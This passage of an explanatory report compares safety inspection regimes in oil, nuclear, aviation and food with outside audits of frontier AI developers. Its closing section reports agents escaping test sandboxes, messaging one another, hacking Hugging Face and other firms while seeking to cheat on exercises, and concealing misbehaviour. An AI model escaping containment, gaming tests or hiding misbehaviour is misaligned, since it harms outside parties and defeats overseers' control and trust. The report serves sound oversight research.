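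### Safety cases in the North Sea

In 1991 the British government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Safety case regulations followed in 1992, and from late 1995 no installation could legally operate without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

A narrower rule from 1989 required emergency shutdown valves on the pipelines that connect platforms, because gas from neighboring platforms had fed the Piper Alpha fire and contributed to the deaths. A safety case also has to cover hazards that these valves don't protect against, such as ship collisions and blowouts.

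The 1992 regulations also required operators to have adequate arrangements for auditing their own safety management. HSE then audited the companies itself, about 20 times in three years, according to Blackmore and Shannon. Its auditors took the main dangers from the safety case and worked out how human error could set off each one. They first interviewed senior managers, then traced the company's policies down to the worksite and took their findings back to the senior managers.

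At one company, the records showed that a shift team was fully trained to operate a gas turbine. But the auditors learned that the company had held the training on the morning after a night shift, when the team was too tired to absorb it. An inspector who checked only the records would have found nothing wrong. Checking what happened in practice could also have exposed the problems with the permits on Piper Alpha.

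No platform in British waters has had a disaster on that scale since, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. If such a disaster would have happened once every 25 years on average without them, there would still be about a one in four chance of none in the 34 years since 1992. Leaks of oil and gas are common enough to be more informative, and operators report far fewer than in the early 1990s. However, North Sea production has fallen by roughly three-quarters since its 1999 peak, and operators improved their equipment over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the decline in leaks is due to safety cases.

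### Splitting the American offshore regulator

Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Minerals Management Service leased the seabed, collected the revenue and regulated the drilling. The Interior Department split up these jobs after the blowout. By late 2011, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement handled safety, and a separate office collected the revenue.

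After the split, the officials responsible for safety no longer answered to a director who also had to bring in leases and revenue. The split did not itself address blowout preventers, but a 2016 well control rule did, for example by requiring preventers on the seabed to have two sets of shearing blades instead of one.

The department also required every operator in federal waters to run a safety management program. Since 2015, an accredited outside firm has had to lead the regular audits of these programs. But the operator still chooses and pays the firm, two of the arrangements that the Gujarat experiment changed. The body that accredits the auditors, the Center for Offshore Safety, was founded by the oil industry.

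Auditing an oil company's program may also reveal little about the people doing the drilling. Most of the crew on the Deepwater Horizon worked for Transocean and other contractors. According to the National Academies' *Safety Culture*, each group of workers on a rig tends to have its own habits and attitudes, and senior executives consistently rate their organization's safety culture higher than frontline workers do. The chapter cites studies that found fewer leaks at offshore installations where staff had better attitudes to safety, though good equipment and management could explain both the attitudes and the fewer leaks. It also says that changes made after a catastrophe are often short-lived.

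No comparable blowout has happened since Macondo, but this is even weaker evidence that the reforms worked than the quiet decades in the North Sea. The rules discredited by the blowout had been in place without a fatal blowout for longer than the time that has passed since Macondo.

In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that "reunifies" the leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). People who had investigated offshore regulation after the blowout warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight. Senator Martin Heinrich, Representative Jared Huffman and two other Democrats asked GAO to examine whether the department was "collapsing the firewall" between developing resources and overseeing safety (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

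*Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reports that in August the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced plans to leave for Halliburton, the oilfield services company that pumped the cement at Macondo. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a job move does not show that an industry has captured its regulator, but it does show how closely the two are connected. That closeness was one reason for wanting safety officials to be separate.

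The same month, the Department of the Interior proposed easing safety requirements for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026) reports that this was the Trump administration's second attempt to do so. The department described the proposal as a way to modernize the rules and develop Alaska's resources while keeping strong safety oversight.

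### What the NRC changed after Davis-Besse

The NRC's task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency also ordered operators of susceptible reactors to look for leaks and boric acid on the lid, and to test the nozzles for cracks that had not yet started to leak.

By about 2005, every susceptible plant had done these inspections, according to NRC's *Significant Improvements Resulting from Implementation of the Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Some plants found small cracks and repaired them, but none found a significant leak or a large deposit of acid. Many later installed new lids made with alloys that resist cracking better, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The reform seems to have worked for this one fault.

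The NRC kept its existing limit on leakage. Its researchers identified equipment that could detect smaller leaks, but the agency decided that the reduction in risk did not justify requiring it. Inspectors would instead check whether plants had a way to notice and correct a worsening trend in leakage. This check would have been appropriate at Davis-Besse, where the leakage stayed well below the limit.

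Other changes could help with faults unrelated to corrosion. The NRC told inspectors to pay more attention to problems that plants had left unresolved for years. It set up a central group to screen reports from all plants every day and pass them to the right specialists. Nobody had done this with the photographs of the rusty lid. The NRC also required at least 90 percent coverage of resident inspector posts and trained inspectors to keep what it called a "questioning attitude".

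As evidence that the training worked, the NRC listed three problems that resident inspectors had noticed: peeling paint inside a containment building, a flooding issue in a turbine building, and a crane whose risks nobody had fully analyzed. These are the kinds of details inspectors at Davis-Besse had overlooked. But the agency picked the examples itself, and inspectors might have noticed the same things before the training.

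*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), an NRC staff paper, reports that the number of events each year that could have led to a serious accident at U.S. reactors fell by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2024. Since 2020, reactors have had about half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. The staff credited better maintenance, modified equipment and additional backup systems, among other things. Inspections may have encouraged some of that work, but the figures cannot show how much.

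### Fewer hours at nuclear plants

The staff presented those figures to justify the largest change to reactor inspections since 2000, which the NRC's commissioners approved in March 2026. Together with cuts in 2025 and changes to security inspections, it reduces routine inspection by 38 percent. A typical site with two reactors would go from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250.

| Inspection | Before | After the 2026 decisions |
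|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 280 hours a year on average | 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year |
| How the company finds and fixes problems | A team visit every two years | A team visit every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope |
| Boric acid corrosion | Part of a wider inspection | Still part of it, with fewer hours |
| Accuracy of the safety figures that companies report | Its own procedure | Folded into other inspections |
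| Security drills | Led by the NRC | Led by the plant while the NRC observes, by 2028 |

The commissioners cut engineering inspections further than their staff had proposed. The staff wanted 175 hours every year, but NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) changed this to every three years. But the commissioners kept a reduced form of the separate team visit on finding and fixing problems, which the staff wanted to abolish. The change to security drills came in a separate vote in April, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

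The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law, also required the NRC to make inspections more efficient, and an executive order by President Trump in May 2025 directed it to "reduce unnecessary burdens". The agency argues that some inspections take a lot of time and turn up very little. Nilsen's CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, written before the vote, quotes Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, telling staff in a video that these inspections "don't yield a lot of safety benefit".

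Some evidence supports this argument. The staff found that, in ten years, the team visits on finding and fixing problems produced no findings above the lowest level of significance. Other inspectors made 12 findings above that level in the same area during their daily work and follow-up of particular problems. Moving hours from the team visits to the resident inspectors could therefore improve safety. But the plan also cuts the resident inspectors' own routine program by a net 232 hours, and uses some of the time this frees to cover work that regional specialists used to do.

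Counting findings is a poor way to judge an inspection that looks for something rare. Suppose a lid corrodes dangerously at one of about 95 reactors every 20 years. A perfect annual inspection of each reactor would find the corrosion once in 1,900 inspections and find nothing in the rest. The staff acknowledged that an inspection can be valuable even if it finds nothing, but they recommended fewer hours for boric acid inspections because of the industry's performance and a survey. The good results since Davis-Besse may be partly due to the inspections they want to shorten.

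The NRC is also raising the threshold for recording minor problems, so its reports will contain fewer findings of very low significance. Plants must still fix every violation. A similar restriction in 2000 kept some of the warning signs at Davis-Besse out of inspection reports. At least one NRC employee formally objected to the new threshold, but the NRC did not publish the objection.

The NRC will now do some inspections remotely if documents and interviews are enough, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Every plant will keep two resident inspectors, and the commissioners ordered extra training for their new duties. The commissioners also ordered a review of the changes' combined effects, which the agency aims to finish in December 2028, and allowed staff to add inspections back if safety performance declines significantly. That safeguard works only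 if staff can see the decline, and Davis-Besse's ratings did not show its decline.

Critics worry about the NRC's independence as well as the cuts to inspection hours. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told CNN that Trump's executive orders had "essentially broken" it, partly because the White House now reviews the agency's safety rules. An NRC employee thought the cuts would not cause a major accident but that inspectors would miss things. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, did not object to a reduction in principle, but said the agency had to evaluate whether it had done the right thing.

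The agency also lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. In September 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur wrote to the NRC's chairman about the inspection cuts and the agency's plans to revise 47 regulations. They asked what results would make the NRC restore a requirement it had removed (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The commissioners' decision in March had not set a numerical threshold for doing so.

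### Tighter delegation and the missing bolts

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 in response to the 737 MAX crashes. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not put undue pressure on them. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

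These rules closely match what went wrong with MCAS and would have given the FAA several chances to discover the fault. They may also help with other design faults, because engineers should find it easier to report problems. An expert panel set up under the law found in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against its delegated engineers, but that it could still affect their pay and their risk of being laid off.

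Another provision required new airliners to have modern crew alerting systems. In 2022, Congress exempted the last two versions of the MAX on the condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data across the MAX fleet. The deadlines depended on approval of the MAX 10, the longest version. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA certified it in October 2026, which brought the fleet requirements into force. The fleet will get this protection against a false sensor reading several years after the crashes.

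On January 5, 2024, minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, then closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had recorded opening it, so no inspector was told to check the bolts.

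The 2020 law mainly addressed aircraft design, and this was a manufacturing fault. A more relevant reform dated from 2019, when the FAA took over the final approval of every finished MAX, a job it had previously delegated to Boeing. The agency had therefore cleared this aircraft a few months earlier, but interior panels already hid the missing bolts, so a government inspector was no better placed to notice the fault than a Boeing employee would have been.

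The FAA then spent six weeks auditing Boeing's production of the MAX. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, and its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, failed 7 of 13. As at the peanut plant, inspectors were much more thorough after the accident than before it. But the problems with Boeing's records of removed parts were already known, and the National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that the FAA's earlier audits had failed to make Boeing fix them.

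The FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month after the blowout and has since raised the limit to 47, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). In July 2026 the agency also let Boeing resume final approval of all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA had been alternating weeks on these approvals since the previous September, and their findings had been similar.

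That comparison is useful, and better than returning the job on trust, but Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, and both sides could miss the same hidden fault. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said government inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, which is a stronger reason for returning the job. Someone watching the rivet repair would have had a much better chance of noticing the open door plug. The benefit depends on the FAA using the time that way.

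### Food auditors and daily inspectors

The Food Safety Modernization Act, signed in January 2011, requires most food plants regulated by the FDA to identify all likely hazards and show that they control them. A peanut processor, for example, has to show that its roaster kills salmonella, which the Blakely plant had never done. The law also gave the FDA power to order recalls and set a minimum frequency for the agency's inspections.

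The same law created a program of accredited private auditors, but only for foreign suppliers. Congress expected the FDA to inspect American plants itself or through the states, but the agency could not inspect most of the foreign plants that export to the United States. The FDA recognizes the bodies that accredit these auditors, and importers can use the auditors' certificates to bring goods in faster. For some risky foods, the FDA can refuse entry without a certificate.

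An accredited auditor who finds a serious danger to public health must tell the FDA immediately, which Peanut Corporation's laboratories did not have to do. But the foreign supplier still pays the auditor, and the program does not cover the private audits that American plants buy to satisfy their customers, such as the one that rated the Blakely plant "superior". GAO reported in January 2025 that the FDA itself was making only about 5 percent of the foreign inspections the law called for.

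Meat plants have a different system, in which government inspectors are present every day of production. In 2024, listeria in liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, made 61 people ill, and 10 of them died. State inspectors worked there under an agreement with the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). In the year before the plant stopped production, they recorded 69 violations, including mold, insects and dripping condensation.

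This outbreak is strong evidence against relying on more frequent inspection alone. The inspectors visited far more often than those at Blakely, did not depend on the company for a fee, and saw the kind of insanitary conditions in which listeria spreads. They wrote up each problem and the plant responded to it, but the violations continued and the plant stayed open. Requiring a shutdown or an outside review after repeated violations would have addressed the failure better than adding another inspector.

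In December 2024 the USDA promised more listeria testing, but in April 2025 it withdrew a proposal to keep raw poultry with high levels of dangerous salmonella off the market. It said public comments had raised issues it needed to consider further. Poultry companies had objected to the cost and questioned the department's authority, while consumer groups said the withdrawal would leave more people ill. The FDA moved to delay by 30 months a rule under the 2011 law that would make contaminated food easier to trace, because companies said they needed more time to exchange the necessary records.

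## How frontier AI developers are checked today

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged that frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, get less rigorous outside scrutiny than food suppliers do. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes regular outside audits. Several of its authors work for organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they might gain from more auditing, but they also know from experience how companies treat outside reviewers.

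Since the proposal appeared in January 2026, Illinois has passed an audit law, the European Union has gained the power to enforce its rules, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors. The table shows the arrangements as of December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who checks, and who pays | Criteria | Access | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | The developer | Its own rules | Complete | The developer can hold back its own model |
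| Private evaluators | Outside testers; the developer sometimes pays | Vary by contract | Usually only questions and answers | None |
| British and US government institutes | Government | Their own tests | Sometimes internal documents | None |
| California and New York laws | The developer reports and the state can check | The law and the developer's framework | Mostly the developer's reports | None, but the state can seek fines |
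| Illinois law, audits from 2028 | An auditor hired by the developer | The law, including its framework requirement | The law sets rules for access | None, but the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Act | Documents and the model itself | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| White House accord | An internal team and an auditor hired by the developer | The developer's own controls | Not specified | None |

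### Rules that developers write for themselves

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. For example, a developer might commit not to release a new model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. The developer chooses the threshold, runs the tests, and decides whether the model has crossed that threshold, and it can also rewrite the framework.

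Brundage and colleagues checked whether the policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic covered four kinds of risk. The policies fully covered information security risks, such as the theft of a model. They only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

California's SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law is designed so that companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies can verify their claims. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety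 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, both laws also require reports on new models and safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers.

### Outside testers

Private evaluators test models at a developer's invitation. At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most had only the access ordinary users have. A few got a model early or saw more of how it worked. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when they tested, what they looked at and what they published. Evaluators also depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Developers often updated their products without inviting anyone to retest them.

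METR, a nonprofit, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its AI might commit sabotage. Outsiders reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic also assessed each other's systems.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release. They do not need the developers' money, but they do need their cooperation. Some developers have let them see internal documents and a model's written reasoning. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a 30-day review of the models most capable of cyberattacks. The review is voluntary, and the government cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

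The government also kept the rules of this review private, Nolan reported in August in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish them. Without the rules, customers and other developers cannot tell what a favorable review means.

Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private firms and have governments set standards, accredit the auditors and punish bad audits. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that splitting the work keeps any one institution from gaining too much control over AI. The plan's weakness is that private auditors depend on the companies they review for business, so they also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce this dependence.

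### Testing a model and auditing an organization

An evaluator tests a model by giving it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and observing what it does. In an organizational audit, an auditor examines the company instead, asking who decides to release a model, whether staff run the tests that the framework requires, what happens after a bad result, and how well the company protects its models from theft.

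An accurate test can still give a false impression of the company. Suppose an evaluator correctly finds that a public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. The company's own staff may be using a stronger, unreleased model without those restrictions. A week later, the company may relax a filter or give the chatbot a new tool. A user may split an attack into harmless-looking steps that the chatbot will help with. A thief may copy the model and run it without filters.

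Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when a reviewer judges a whole company from one part of it. They therefore want auditors to examine the company's range of models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

Testing is still necessary when the organization is audited. BP's process safety auditors at Texas City concentrated on management systems and reported no fault specific to the unit that later exploded. An AI developer could likewise follow all its procedures and release a model that is dangerous in a way nobody tested for. In late 2025, however, outside reviewers of AI mostly tested models and seldom looked at how developers were run.

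### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The costs and dates are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the later dates assume heavy investment.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company says | Already |
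| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

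The best practice in January 2026 was AAL-1, and METR's review of Anthropic's report was among the first examples. At this level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would mostly accept the company's account of how it trained the system, and would not know whether the company had other systems. The conclusion would also go out of date quickly.

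At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads records of its decisions and interviews staff in several departments. The auditor also checks that the model under review is the one customers use. An audit like this should reveal whether the company was careless or reported only its best results. It is much less likely to expose fraud, because the company could keep a dangerous project out of the areas the auditor samples.

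AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch deliberate deception, including secretly training a model. Training takes a lot of computing power, so the auditor would look for computer time that the company cannot explain. But this is hard to do precisely. If a company has 100,000 chips and the auditor can account for 97 percent of their time over a year, the missing 3 percent is equivalent to 3,000 chips running all year, which could be enough to train a substantial model.

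The company must also be unable to forge the records. At AAL-4, auditors would rely on tamper-evident logs and on chips that can produce proof of what they have run, and would destroy some chips to check that nobody had altered them. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible, because much of this technology was not ready.

Developers have a good reason to resist such deep access, since an auditor who can see everything could leak a valuable and dangerous model. One answer is a sealed computing environment, where the auditor can test the model but not copy it, and the company cannot watch the tests. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

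Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even under AAL-2, the public would have to rely on the companies not to lie, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied on FirstEnergy. Brundage and colleagues accept this partly because more thorough audits cost more, and a company with less dangerous systems may not need them.

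### Compulsory audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. The requirement, in SB 315, applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*, they must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit starting on January 1, 2028. The rest of the law closely follows California's and New York's laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

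A compliance audit checks whether the developer has done what the law requires. The developer must have a framework that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models, but it writes that framework itself. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill, also lists rules on what auditors may see and what the developer must publish about the results.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These reports could give an auditor some evidence of how well the framework works in practice.

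OpenAI endorsed the law, which lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost about the same amount.

Two other states are working on rules for who may audit AI. California passed one law that starts a process for setting audit standards and another that creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from auditing. Virginia told a legislative commission to study how to license auditors. This account comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones.

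### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can make the developer restrict the model or take it off the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 200 times the most that Illinois can seek for a repeat violation.

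The criteria are broader too. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Brundage and colleagues found that this code fully covers misuse, unintended behavior and information security. The laws in California and New York fully cover only information security.

However, the Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before release. The Commission can decide whether to investigate once the model is on sale.

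### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on AI safety. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and stop them from hacking other systems;
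- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Under the accord quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the external auditor must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor following this wording would go further than BP's auditors, who mostly checked that systems existed. But the company decides what it intends the controls to do, so weak controls that worked as designed could pass.

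The accord set no dates, but on December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. There is no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

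The accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai argued in Fortune (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and could benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. The criticism is still fair, because one company could commission an AAL-1 audit and another an AAL-2 audit, and both would have kept the promise.

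Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. The accord does have one practical advantage over the Illinois law, because the companies are due to have auditors a year earlier.

The version of the FRONTIER Act before the House in September, a bipartisan bill, would have required independent audits of the largest developers' models. OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time the company had backed a federal audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Trump opposed federal legislation, and by early December Congress had passed no bill to regulate frontier AI.

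## Which of these weaknesses could recur in AI verification

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had left the companies' test environments and hacked other organizations. Like the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse, these incidents did limited harm, but they make it possible to compare what happened inside a developer with what its reviewers had said. They also provide evidence on most of the seven steps of a safety review.

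### Agents that left their tests

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with exercises in sandboxes, virtual computers that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found security holes in an internal server that supplied them with software. They used the server to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for ways to cheat on the exercises.

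About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 95 percent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship public model.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left the first messages and reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed both in late May |
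| June 26 | Gained administrator access to the software server | METR published a review of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Security staff closed one route, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume |
| July 8–9 | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.6 |
| July 10–13 | Found Hugging Face passwords and broke in | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16 |
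| July 19–21 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, stop the tests and disclose its role |

Anthropic began rereading the records of its own hacking tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). Moyo's *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked more than 141,000 test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organizations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had told the models that the test environments were sealed. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm it ran the tests with, had left the environments connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In one test, the fictional company the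 model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one.

Anthropic had found a fourth case by September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). In October it disclosed that agents had meddled with government websites during testing, according to *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026).

Both companies ran the tests without the safeguards used in their public products, to measure what the models could do. That is a reasonable way to test, but it left the sandbox as the main protection for everyone else.

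### What reviewers had said beforehand

In its June review, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and that the model sometimes concealed misbehavior. METR called OpenAI's detection and reporting of such behavior "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment", meaning disastrous behavior that the developer did not intend. It also credited OpenAI with extensively monitoring how its staff used the models.

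OpenAI later estimated that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had not been running any version of the system on these tests.

METR had warned that outsiders without deep access to the company's systems could not check whether models were learning to evade monitoring, and that the public should not treat its review as formal oversight. Published accounts do not make clear whether OpenAI had told METR what OpenAI's own team saw in May.

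OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report of July 9, judged that the company's safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" of the new models. This judgment was about the public products, so it could have been correct even while agents were breaking out of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's internal checks are a clearer example of a false pass, because the company says it had tested and validated the sandbox that the agents escaped.

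The record contains little about Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the company's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. No published review from before the incidents appears to have examined whether the hacking tests were cut off from the internet.

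### Scores that describe the model

The Deepwater Horizon's injury rate was a poor indicator of the risk of a blowout. Similarly, a benchmark score can be accurate but still be a poor indicator of how a developer runs its tests.

METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Even a precise figure would not have shown whether the sandbox was sealed, whether the monitors were on, or who could stop a test.

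The evidence that this weakness has recurred is strong. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, and the incidents of 2026 depended heavily on how the companies had set up their tests. But tests of AI models can be more informative than injury counts. For example, METR's finding that the model often cheated was relevant because the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat.

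### Short tests of rare behavior

Piper Alpha's inspectors made brief visits and saw a small sample of the work. Outside reviews of AI have also been short, and the behavior reviewers look for may be much rarer than unsigned work permits were on Piper Alpha.

If each of Anthropic's first three incidents occurred in only one test run out of 141,000, a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing any of the three. A 50 percent chance would have required reading about 29,000 runs.

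Time on site has been limited too. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had planned for two days, and invited them back twice. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyze most of it, and they sometimes took a while to notice the agents' errors. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

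This weakness therefore already exists, although it may shrink. According to Charnock and colleagues, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised to make that access ongoing.

### Evidence that the developer selects

At Davis-Besse, the regulator relied on the operator's description of its inspections and did not independently review the results. METR had more direct evidence in the Hugging Face investigation, including over a thousand unredacted records of what agents did and "thought". But OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the agreed scope left out the agents' activity in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and its plans for fixing them. An auditor of the whole organization would probably have started with those topics.

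OpenAI could also redact any information that was not public. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise in its report. The June review had similar terms, and METR said it had not changed any conclusions at OpenAI's request. In 2025, evaluators of GPT-5 had already needed OpenAI's approval to publish work they did before the model's release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

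OpenAI supplied more data when METR pointed out gaps. It first provided about 285 records selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later almost 1,200 found with a simpler and broader search. METR then tested how complete the records were, which was a much better check than accepting a folder of permits from the host. It picked 100 agent messages at random and looked for the records of the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its records were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the main message board. The records captured a bit over 90 percent of the activity itself, because many of them had gaps.

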